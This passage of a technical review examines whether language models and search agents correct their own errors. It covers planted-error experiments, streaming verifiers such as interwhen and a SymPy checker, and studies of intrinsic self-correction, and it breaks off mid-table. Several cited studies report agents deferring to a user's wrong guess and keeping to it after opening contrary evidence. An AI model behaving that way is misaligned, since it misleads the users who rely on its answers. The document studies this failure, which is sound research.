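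These small models did worse with Search-o1's prompting than with a single search, so the method's success with QwQ doesn't extend to them. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of each of AutoRefine's two additions. The 3-billion-parameter base model scored 31.2% with neither, 37.6% with the summaries alone, and 40.5% with the extra reward as well. With 7 billion parameters, AutoRefine's lead over Search-R1 is less certain, because Shi and colleagues measured Search-R1 at 40.8% rather than 43.1%.

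### Finding a fact or overturning a claim

A search can help by supplying a fact the model lacked, such as how Gianni Versace died. It can also overturn something already in the trace, as when a document that gives 1859 reaches a model that has written 1869. Only the second is self-correction, but a benchmark that scores final answers combines the two. Let $w$ be the share of runs in which the model has written a wrong claim before the relevant document arrives, $c$ the share of those runs that still end correctly, and $f$ the share of all other runs that do. Then

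$$\text{accuracy} = wc + (1 - w)f$$

Training can raise accuracy without changing the correction rate $c$. The model may learn to search before it commits itself, which lowers $w$, or to find more facts, which raises $f$. The rewards in Search-R1 and AutoRefine don't distinguish these gains from better correction either, since a model gets the same reward for avoiding an error as for withdrawing one.

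Measuring $c$ requires a record of what the model claimed before the evidence arrived. There is little direct evidence that includes such a record. In the closest tests, researchers plant a wrong claim instead of waiting for the model to make one during its search.

### Returning a model's own wrong answer

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) had four open-weight models answer 830 difficult research questions without documents. They put each model's wrong answers back into the conversation as earlier assistant replies, then supplied passages. They compared the model's response with the one it gave when it saw the same passages without the wrong answer. The experiment covered 709 questions and 26,665 test conditions.

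When the passages contained the right answer, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss repeated a confidently stated error in only 0.6% to 3.0% of responses. The fourth model, Nemotron 3 Nano, repeated it in 27.5%, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. When the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, the models often declined to answer. When they did answer, they repeated the error 81.8% of the time.

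Finding the evidence was harder. In a separate test on 100 questions, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron had to search for it themselves after a hedged version of the wrong answer was planted. The share of runs that ended with that answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 29% to 26% and Nemotron's rose from 13% to 19%, so the planted answer seems mainly to have changed which wrong answer the agents gave. In eight of the ten runs where Qwen3.5 repeated the planted answer, its search results included the page with the right answer, but it opened that page in only three. Nemotron did not retrieve the page in any of its 21 such runs.

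Pagadala and colleagues then intervened on about 25 questions per model. When they put the right page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked much better for Qwen3.5, which answered 21 of 25 questions correctly despite the planted error. Nemotron answered only 9 of 26 correctly. Across runs with and without the error, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer in 19 of 51, although the passage was in its context from the start.

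These results suggest that some models readily correct themselves once they have the right passage, and that search agents often fail before they get it. But the passage was already in the agent's context before it began to search, and the error was a single sentence from an earlier turn. A claim that the model reached through its own reasoning and built on for several steps may be harder to correct.

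### Where contrary evidence gets lost

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tracked the evidence through each stage of a search. They built small collections of fictional documents, so that models could not already know the answers, and added a wrong guess to the user's question: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Each model worked through about 200 collections with and without the guess, using at most eight searches and document openings.

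Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy. Six other models did.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Drop in runs that found contrary evidence (points) | Drop in runs that opened it (points) | Wrong guess followed after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% of 66 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% of 51 |
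| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% of 135 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% of 146 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% of 148 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary documents, and Qwen3-Next found them but often didn't open them. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku usually opened them but still followed the wrong guess in a sizeable share of runs. These three models showed entrenchment, which means keeping to a wrong course after receiving correct information against it. The GPT result needs some caution because the search tool matches keywords, so a query containing the wrong name returns documents about that name even if the agent is trying to disprove the guess. Deference may also explain part of the effect, since the guess came from a user. The effects were smaller and less consistent when Xiao and Yu had the models state their own hypothesis before searching.

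Telling the agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis had mixed results. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30.1 points, though it opened contrary documents about as often as before. MiniMax opened them more often, but its accuracy fell 10.5 points.

Xiao and Yu tested a situation closer to an error in the middle of a run. They filled the agent's history with ten searches along a dead end and measured whether it later switched to the productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in every run without a history, in 87% of runs after ten neutral searches, and in 23.5% after the dead-end searches. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead-end searches than after the neutral ones, and MiniMax showed almost no difference.

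### What agents do with the documents they retrieve

Studies that don't manipulate the model's runs cover more natural behaviour, but they rarely isolate cases where a search result contradicts the model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, this information came from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved text in more than half of the queries, and the share passed 60% later in the search. After a search returned evidence for the right answer, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the unused evidence may have repeated what the model already had.

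The same work removed every document that supported the right answer and left misleading ones in place. Without search, six models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the remaining documents, the average fell to 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the fall to agents that search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But an agent that kept its guess would have scored about as well as it did without search, so the fall suggests that many agents dropped correct answers or never gave an answer.

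Agents that analyse scientific data also sometimes correct themselves and sometimes ignore what they find. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), agents failed to use a result they had gathered in 68% of traces, and revised a belief because evidence refuted it in 26%. A language model assigned these labels, and a trace without a revision may have had nothing to revise. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the evidence behind questions with known answers. Agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. They saw the original and reversed evidence in separate runs, so this measures how much their answers depend on the data, not whether they retract something they have written.

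Agents do sometimes reverse their estimates within a single trace. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs (2026)* describes an agent estimating the probability that a map website would adopt the name "Gulf of America" by a deadline. The agent put it at 5%, raised it to 65% after finding a presidential order, and held it there through seven inconclusive steps. In its final reasoning, the agent considered that the site used static maps and lowered the estimate by 37 points. The site did not adopt the name by the deadline.

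Long searches give models many chances for such a reversal but turn up little new evidence to prompt one. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that 77% to 94% of search episodes added nothing new, and that agents rarely found later what they had missed early on. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined logs of more than 14 million real search requests and found that agents tended to refine their current line of search rather than broaden it or go back.

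Some systems therefore build error correction into the controller. *Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) records which earlier finding each step depends on. When a contradiction appears, the system repairs the step that introduced the error and invalidates everything derived from it. *Harness-Search* (2026) adds an auditor that can reject an agent's attempt to finish and send it back to search. In 1,667 rejections, the agent had not yet retrieved every document that supported the answer, and further searching found a missing one in 347 of those cases. In another 1,277 rejections, the agent had already retrieved them all.

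## Can an outside verifier catch an error as it is written and get it repaired?

The auditor in Harness-Search acts only when an agent tries to finish. A verifier can act earlier by checking the model's text as the model writes it and interrupting only when a check fails. For the Darwin question, it would have to flag 1869 before the model subtracts 1809 and writes 60. Of three recent designs, one replaces the faulty text, while the other two leave it in the prefix and rely on the model to repair it.

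### Replacing a faulty sentence

Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, describe a system called Streaming-VR, short for streaming verification and refinement. It divides the work among three models:

1. The response model writes a sentence, $s_t$.
2. A verifier reads the answer so far and labels the new sentence true or false. The verifier is Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, with extra training for this task.
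3. A true sentence stays. If the label is false, a stronger model, GPT-4o, rewrites the sentence, using the original prompt and the sentences that came before.
4. The corrected text becomes the context for checking the next sentence.

With $\tilde{a}_{\le t-1}$ for the corrected answer so far, the sentence that goes into the answer is

$$\tilde{s}_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if } \mathrm{Verifier}([\tilde{a}_{\le t-1}, s_t]) = \text{True} \\ \mathrm{Refiner}(s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

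The rewriting model gets no new documents, so GPT-4o can correct 1869 to 1859 only if it learned the date in training or the date is in a passage already in the prompt. Streaming-VR therefore mostly transfers knowledge from a stronger model, which is consistent with Ko and colleagues' results on ASQA without documents. Scores for factual correctness rose from 20.7 to 29.6 for Mistral 7B and from 23.7 to 29.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The score for GPT-4o's own answers fell from 34.8 to 29.4, probably because the system changed sentences that were already correct. When Mistral 7B did the rewriting instead, Llama's score didn't change.

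The comparison method waits for the whole answer and has GPT-4o rewrite all of it if any sentence is false. Its answers were about as good as Streaming-VR's, but Streaming-VR rewrote 39.8% fewer tokens on ASQA and 31.5% fewer on QuoteSum, a dataset whose answers combine quotations from several sources. In a timing test with Llama as the rewriter, corrections took 3.07 seconds per question with Streaming-VR and 5.98 with the comparison method.

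However, the experiment only simulated streaming. Ko and colleagues generated complete answers, split them into sentences and corrected the sentences in order. The response model never continued from a corrected sentence, so the results don't show whether an early repair prevents later mistakes. Some indirect evidence suggests that it might. Among Llama's answers with at least one false sentence, every sentence from the first error onward was false in 26.3% on ASQA and 48.9% on QuoteSum. But these figures include answers whose only false sentence was the last one.

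### Checking a fork of the reasoning

A long reasoning trace is harder to check sentence by sentence, because the model tries out ideas and abandons them. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, deal with this by having the model report its progress in a separate run. One of their tasks asks how many right turns there are on the route through a maze. It works like this:

1. The model writes its trace as usual. After every 40 paragraph breaks, the controller creates a fork, a second run that starts from the same prefix.
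2. In the fork, a prompt tells the model to list its current position, its next move and its turn counts in a fixed format.
3. A program compares these with the map. It looks for moves through walls and for turns counted wrongly.
4. The main run continues in the meantime. If the check passes, or if the fork didn't supply a value the program needs, nothing happens.
5. If the check fails, the controller deletes everything the main run has written since the fork, adds the program's feedback and lets the model continue.

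The request for a progress report never enters the main run, so it can't distract the model. But the faulty move came before the fork, so it stays in the prefix, and the model still has to retract it. The system allows five corrections and returns "No solution" if the model needs more. With agents, the controller runs some checks in parallel, but it waits for the result before a tool call that changes something, such as issuing a refund, because deleting text can't undo a refund.

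Bhat and colleagues measured the effect of the feedback by replaying saved traces and making the model answer at once, with or without the feedback. On the mazes, which are multiple-choice questions, the first piece of feedback in a trace raised the average probability of the right option from 0.40 to 0.88. Averaged over all feedback, the increase was 32.6 percentage points on the mazes but only 7.9 on SpatialMap, a set of questions about where places lie relative to each other.

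### Checking equations with SymPy

Mathematical derivations need no fork, because the model already writes equations that a program can read. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check these equations with SymPy, a computer algebra library:

1. Text-matching rules pick out each equation as soon as the model completes it. A chain such as $a = b = c$ becomes two equations.
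2. The controller skips definitions, such as $x = \theta/A$, and equations with different variables on each side. The second rule excludes many equations that the model is meant to solve, such as $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$, which holds only for one value of $x$.
3. SymPy calculates both sides. If they contain variables, it substitutes sample numbers and compares the results.
4. If the sides disagree, the controller keeps the faulty line, deletes whatever follows it and inserts an objection in the model's own voice.

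In their example, the objection begins "Wait, the line above is not correct". It then gives -0.193147 as the value of the left side and 0.140186 as the value of the right, and ends with "Let me redo that step." It doesn't explain the mistake. One slip that would produce exactly these values is starting a series one term late:

$$\sum_{n=3}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^n}{n} \approx -0.193147 \qquad\qquad \sum_{n=4}^{\infty} \frac{(-1)^n}{n} \approx 0.140186$$

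The two values differ by 1/3, the size of the missing term. A model could work backwards from that difference to find the error, or it could redo the step. In both cases it has more information than it would get from a bare "Wait", which includes neither the location of the error nor the evidence for it.

Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds and runs on an ordinary processor, so it doesn't use the graphics chips that run the model. The rollbacks removed an average of 1.4 to 15.6 tokens, depending on the model, so the verifier catches an error before the model has written much that builds on it.

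| | Streaming-VR | interwhen | SymPy checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Every sentence | Progress reported in a fork | Equations in the text |
| What makes the judgement | A trained model | Usually a program | SymPy |
| What happens to the faulty text | GPT-4o replaces it | It stays, followed by feedback | It stays, followed by an objection |
| What happens if errors continue | GPT-4o rewrites each flagged sentence | "No solution" after five corrections | No more objections after three rollbacks |

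The last row matters to anyone who relies on the answers. After its third rollback, the SymPy system lets the model finish, errors included.

### Catching errors and repairing them

Elimelech and colleagues tested their system on 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics. Three open-weight models each attempted every problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

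| Model | Accuracy without checker (%) | Accuracy with checker (%) | Answers interrupted (%) | Gain among flagged answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 53.1 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 41.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 6.0 |

The models used 6% to 7% more tokens, mostly to redo steps. For the last column, Elimelech and colleagues ran the checker over the finished answers that the models had written without help and noted which ones it would have flagged. Accuracy among unflagged answers didn't change detectably, so the overall gain is roughly the share of answers flagged times the gain among them. For Qwen3-30B, 53% of 10.2 points is about 5.4, close to the 5.6 points in the table.

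Gains of 6 to 10 points mean that the objection often failed to correct an answer. Without help, between 22% and 72% of each model's wrong answers contained an error the checker could find. When the checker intervened, 21% to 51% of those answers were corrected, so half or more stayed wrong in nearly every case. Even these figures probably overstate the method's effect, because the models solve many problems on some attempts and not on others, and a fresh attempt would sometimes succeed without any objection. The gain among flagged answers is a fairer measure because it compares the same kind of answer with and without the intervention.

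For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it solved without help on some but not all of four other attempts. The objection contains no method for solving the problem, so it makes sense that it helps a model that can do the work but sometimes makes mistakes. With the checker, the number of problems Qwen3-30B got right on all five attempts rose from 796 to 958. For the weaker Qwen3-4B, that number went from 254 to 255.

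Bhat and colleagues express the combination of catching and repairing in a simple probability model. Suppose a run has gone wrong. The probability that it is back on course after the next step is

$$b = \beta\,\phi + (1-\beta)\,\gamma$$

Compared with no checking, the improvement is $\beta(\phi - \gamma)$, where $\beta$ is the probability that the verifier catches the error, $\phi$ is the probability that the model recovers after feedback, and $\gamma$ is the probability that it recovers without any. Checking therefore helps only if the verifier catches some errors and the model recovers more often with feedback than without it. For two rules in a customer-service test, where logs show exactly whether the agent complied, the verifier caught every violation ($\beta = 1$), and the model fixed every one it was told about ($\phi = 1$) but none by itself ($\gamma = 0$). Results in symbolic mathematics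 are evidently far from this.

### Does checking midway beat checking a finished answer?

Bhat and colleagues compared interwhen with several other ways of using extra computation, using the version of Qwen3-30B that writes a reasoning trace. In "feedback at the end", the same model criticises and revises its finished answer up to four times. In "best of four", it writes four answers and picks one. Besides the mazes and SpatialMap, the tasks were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), ZebraLogic (puzzles about who lives in which house) and Verina (writing code or formal specifications in the language Lean).

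| Task | No verifier (%) | Feedback at the end (%) | Best of four (%) | interwhen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Maze | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.6 | 97.7 |
| SpatialMap | 74.7 | 73.9 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 95.5 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 79.2 | 92.7 | 96.8 | 92.2 |
| Verina, code | 56.1 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 71.6 |
| Verina, specifications | 25.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 37.0 |

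Best of four uses about four times as many tokens as a single answer, while interwhen used between 0.6 and 1.5 times as many. Interwhen led clearly on four of the seven tasks, but both alternatives beat it on the largest logic puzzles. The same happened with a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, which scored 23.4% on those puzzles without help, 29.2% with interwhen and 43.8% with best of four. Letting interwhen start over up to four times raised its score to 50.5%, for about three times the tokens of a single answer. Tree of Thoughts, which develops several partial solutions and scores them as it goes, used roughly 7 to 18 times as many tokens with Qwen3-30B and did worse than interwhen on every task.

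These comparisons give interwhen an advantage, because its verifiers are exact programs and the alternatives depend on the model's own judgement. Bhat and colleagues therefore ran another test in which both systems used the same programs and had up to four attempts. They compared interwhen with a system that checked only the finished answer and ran the model again if the check failed. The description suggests that each new attempt in that system started from scratch. If so, it is close to drawing up to four samples and keeping the first one that passes, so the test also shows how well drawing several samples works when exact programs check the answers.

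| Task | Checked at the end: accuracy (%) | Checked midway: accuracy (%) | Checked at the end: tokens (%) | Checked midway: tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 106 | 69 |
| Maze | 88.8 | 97.9 | 100 | 133 |
| SpatialMap | 74.8 | 85.3 | 100 | 154 |
| ZebraLogic | 99.5 | 99.9 | 109 | 112 |
| ZebraLogic, largest puzzles | 97.4 | 99.5 | 145 | 117 |
| Verina, code | 64.0 | 76.5 | 216 | 226 |
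| Verina, specifications | 33.3 | 42.3 | 270 | 279 |

Token counts are relative to a single answer without a verifier. Checking midway was at least as accurate as checking at the end on every task, but timing may not be the main reason. On Maze and SpatialMap, the system that checked at the end used almost exactly as many tokens as a single answer, so it hardly ever asked for a second attempt. The finished answer to a maze question is just one of four options, while the trace contains a route that the program can check. Much of interwhen's lead on these tasks probably comes from having more to check.

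The Game of 24 is closer to a pure test of timing, because a program can fully check the finished answer. The two systems were equally accurate on it, and midway checking used about a third fewer tokens. On Verina, midway checking was 12.5 points better, even though the compiler can test finished code as well as partial code. This result is harder to interpret because interwhen also passes on the compiler's error messages, which a system that starts from scratch would lose.

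A fairer baseline would check every step of a finished trace and return the specific errors. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system. A model translates the finished trace into a structured language in which every step lists the earlier steps it relies on. Programs test the calculations, another call to a model judges the steps that no program can test, and the original model gets a list of errors by step. Bhat and colleagues' experiments don't include such a system, so they don't show how much of the benefit depends on interrupting the model.

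*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on timing, because it varies how much text the model writes between checks. Its controller measures the model's uncertainty over each unit of text and sends the most uncertain units to a verifier. If the verifier rejects a unit, the controller deletes it and has the model write it again with the verifier's feedback in the prefix, while lowering the probability of the tokens the model chose the first time. If the verifier also rejects the new version, the controller goes back to the end of the last unit the verifier accepted, and the model continues from there. Qwen3-14B was both the writer and the verifier.

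| Benchmark | No verifier (%) | 1 sentence per unit (%) | 4 sentences (%) | 32 sentences (%) | 128 sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 36.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| LiveBench (reasoning) | 44.0 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 45.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48.0 | 55.6 | 56.1 | 49.7 | 50.0 |

Units of one to four sentences worked about equally well, but most of the benefit was gone at 128 sentences. I would expect this if late checks let errors spread. But longer units also average the uncertainty over more text, so one doubtful step may no longer trigger a check. The 10-point gain on AIME is small in absolute terms, since it amounts to three of the test's 30 problems.

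Deleting the rejected text wasn't enough because, according to Gao and colleagues, a model asked to try again often writes the same thing. The AIME score was 33.3% with feedback but unchanged token probabilities, and 30.3% with changed probabilities but no feedback. A better verifier helped more than either feedback or changed probabilities. Qwen3-4B scored 13.3% on AIME without help, 16.7% when it checked its own work and 33.3% when Qwen3-14B checked it. The last score beat Qwen3-14B's unaided score, but on LiveBench the same pairing scored lower than Qwen3-14B alone.

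### What interwhen guarantees

Bhat and colleagues describe interwhen as sound, meaning that every answer it returns has passed all its verifiers. That guarantee depends on the fork reporting the model's progress correctly, which it nearly always did. Of about 12,000 maze reports, 5 were wrong and 15 were missing a value.

An output can pass every verifier and still be wrong. In the Game of 24, passing nearly guarantees a correct answer, because the program confirms that the expression uses each number once and equals 24. For Verina, the verifier is the Lean compiler, which can accept code that does the wrong thing. For SpatialMap, a logic solver rejects claims that contradict the description of the map, but it accepts claims that are compatible with the description and don't follow from it.

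For agents, the guarantee depends on the quality of the rules. Bhat and colleagues had a frontier model turn written policies into verifiers and tested them on telecom support tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Qwen3-30B completed 32.2% of the tasks without verifiers and 42.1% with verifiers based on the policy. They then examined the model's failures on ten training tasks and added rules that the policy lacked. For instance, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. The added rules raised the score to 71.1%, and a further check for tool calls required by the user's request raised it to 87.7%.

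Most of that gain therefore came from rules that weren't in the policy, and some of those rules reflect the benchmark more than the job. A company that started with only its policy document should expect a gain closer to the first improvement of 10 points. With all three kinds of check, GPT-5.4, a stronger model, improved only from 55.0% to 57.7% on the travel-booking tasks in VitaBench, a different benchmark. Bhat and colleagues can use Lean to prove that a verifier's code matches a formal version of a rule, but a person still has to confirm that the formal version matches what the policy means.

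### Errors that pass every check

SymPy receives one equation at a time and never sees the problem. If the model misreads the problem and solves the wrong one correctly, every equation passes. A bad strategy can pass too, because its equations can all be true without leading to the answer. SymPy can't catch mistakes in prose either. In the Darwin answer, the model might write $1869 - 1809 = 60$, and the wrong age would pass because the subtraction is correct. SymPy can also wrongly flag an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions, such as $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ where $x$ is positive.

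VeryTrace partly addresses misreadings of the question. One model extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the trace, so it can't leave out a constraint just because the trace violates it. VeryTrace can then check the trace against that list. But the model that extracts the list may misread the question in the same way as the model that wrote the trace.

Once-More has a different gap, because its verifier checks only the units that the uncertainty score selects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss confident errors, a weakness FLARE shares. The score's definition is also puzzling. It is the exponential of the average of $-\log q$ over the five most likely next tokens, where $q$ is a token's probability. If all five have a probability of 20%, the score is 5. If one has 99% and the others share the remaining 1% equally, the score is about 121. A high score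 is supposed to mean uncertainty, so either the printed formula is wrong or the trigger sometimes selects text the model was sure of.

A model used as a verifier, as in Streaming-VR, can at least judge an ordinary sentence about when a book came out. But it relies on its own parametric knowledge and whatever is in the prompt, so a verifier that had also learned 1869 as the publication date would accept the sentence.

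## Can a model correct its own mistakes without outside information?

A model that checks its own work without outside information can use only its training and the prefix. Fixing an error this way is called intrinsic self-correction, and it could still work for some mistakes. In the Darwin example, 1869 was an unlucky sample, so a second look might well produce the right year. The model would probably repeat 1869 if it had learned that date in training.

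### Drafting and revising

Early methods asked the model to revise a finished answer. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for the whole loop. The model writes a draft $y_0$, then feedback $fb_0$ on that draft, then a new version, and repeats this up to four times. Each revision is conditioned on the full history:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

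Here $x$ is the task, $p_{\text{refine}}$ is a prompt with worked examples of revision, and $\|$ joins pieces of text.

The loop worked well where quality is a matter of degree. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first versions, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Its maths accuracy barely rose, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback step was the weak point, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in maths exceeded 5 points.

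Two other methods from the same year are often cited as examples of self-correction, but they get at least some of their information about errors from outside the model. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent gets a success signal or a score from its environment, writes a short summary of what went wrong, and has that summary in its context on the next attempt. This raised success in the household game AlfWorld by 22 points over 12 rounds. The model in *CRITIC* (2023) uses external tools to check its output, writes a critique based on the results and revises, stopping once it concludes in a critique that the output is correct.

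### How answer labels inflated the gains

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some of the largest reported gains depended on access to the correct answers. In those experiments, including Reflexion's, a program compared each answer with the reference and stopped the self-correction loop as soon as the two matched. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this check on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and HotpotQA.

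| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | Up to two rounds, stopped by labels (%) | Two rounds, no labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The labels protect every right answer from being changed. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $p$ the chance that a round of revision fixes a wrong answer, and $q$ the chance that it spoils a right one. After one round,

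$$\text{with labels: } a + (1-a)p \qquad\qquad \text{without labels: } a(1-q) + (1-a)p$$

Accuracy can't fall if correct-answer labels are used to limit revision to wrong answers. Without labels, the model may also change right answers, so accuracy rises only if $(1-a)p > aq$, where $a$ is the initial accuracy, $p$ is the probability of fixing a wrong answer, and $q$ is the probability of spoiling a right one. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, where $a$ is 0.955, $p$ would have to be more than 21 times $q$.

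Labels can even make guessing look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong. If it had picked an untried option at random each time the loop continued, it would have found the right answer to half of those questions after two rounds. Its score would have risen from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is most of the gain to the 89.7% in the table.

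The evidence that self-correction makes answers worse is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't improve them. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell sharply after a prompt told it to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. GPT-4-Turbo, tested with three prompts that were more neutral, lost between 0.5 and 3 percentage points after two rounds, or one to six of the 200 questions in each benchmark.

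Huang and colleagues also found that a better first prompt can remove the benefit of revision. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44% to 67%. When the prompt included that instruction, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. Voting can also be more accurate than debate with the same number of responses. On GSM8K problems, debate between several copies of a model reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

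### The same error in the user's message and in the model's output

In all of these experiments, a prompt asks the model to look for a mistake, but a model that is still writing gets no such request. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct errors in their own unfinished output without being asked. It placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the planted error was that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

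If a model corrects the error in one position, it must have the knowledge to correct it in the other. Tsui therefore measures the difference with a ratio, the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own output}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

If a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time after an error in its own output and 80% of the time after the same error from a user, its blind spot is $1 - 0.30/0.80 = 0.625$, or 62.5%. A value of 0 means the source of the error makes no difference, and a negative value means the model corrects errors in its own output more often than the same errors from a user. The ratio doesn't show overall accuracy, since accuracies of 3% and 8% also give 62.5%.

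The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. The errors included wrong answers to trivial questions, reasoning errors that GPT-4.1 inserted into GSM8K solutions, and real mistakes by other language models. Two closed models that allowed prefilling also showed the blind spot, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it scored with reasoning on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The word itself carries no information about the error, but its position shows where the error is, because Tsui added it directly after text he knew to be wrong. A system without a verifier lacks that information.

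Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. The median example had none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. He then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were unrelated to maths, yet the improvement carried over to maths problems, so the training seems to have taught a general habit of correction.

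He also found a trace of the effect inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each planted error, he recorded the model's internal activations $h$ at the last token of the error in both positions, and averaged the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(i)}_{\text{own output}} - h^{(i)}_{\text{user's message}}\right)$$

This vector is the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of it while a model processed an error in its own output made the model correct the error more often. A vector computed on GSM8K errors also worked on the other two datasets. Random vectors of the same length mostly did not increase correction. Subtracting too large a multiple did harm, lowering Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions from 48.6% to 27.3% at the strongest setting.

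"Wait" barely moves the activations along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that such words tend to come before a re-examination.

### Errors that the model made itself

Tests with planted errors don't show how often a model could have corrected its own mistakes. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made in maths and factual answers and had not corrected, then showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

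Tsui treats this range as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, because another prompt might lead it to correct more. He can't calculate a blind spot for these errors, since the models had by definition corrected none of them in their own output. Still, changing the position often determined whether a model corrected a planted error, whereas at least 89% of natural errors remained uncorrected after the change.

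Lack of knowledge is one likely reason. An experimenter can plant an error in a problem that the model solves easily, whereas a natural error often occurs because the model can't solve the problem. The original slip in the Darwin example is an exception, and planted errors probably represent slips of that kind fairly well. They are less informative about errors that occur because the model learned a date wrongly or doesn't understand a method.

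### How often models recover from a planted error

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors early in a solution. A model wrote the first 100 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B altered a number, an operator or a key phrase in them, and the first model continued from the altered text. In a second version, every model continued from openings written by a different model. The figures below are the percentages of problems solved. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

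| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error in own opening | GSM8K, error in another model's opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error in own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
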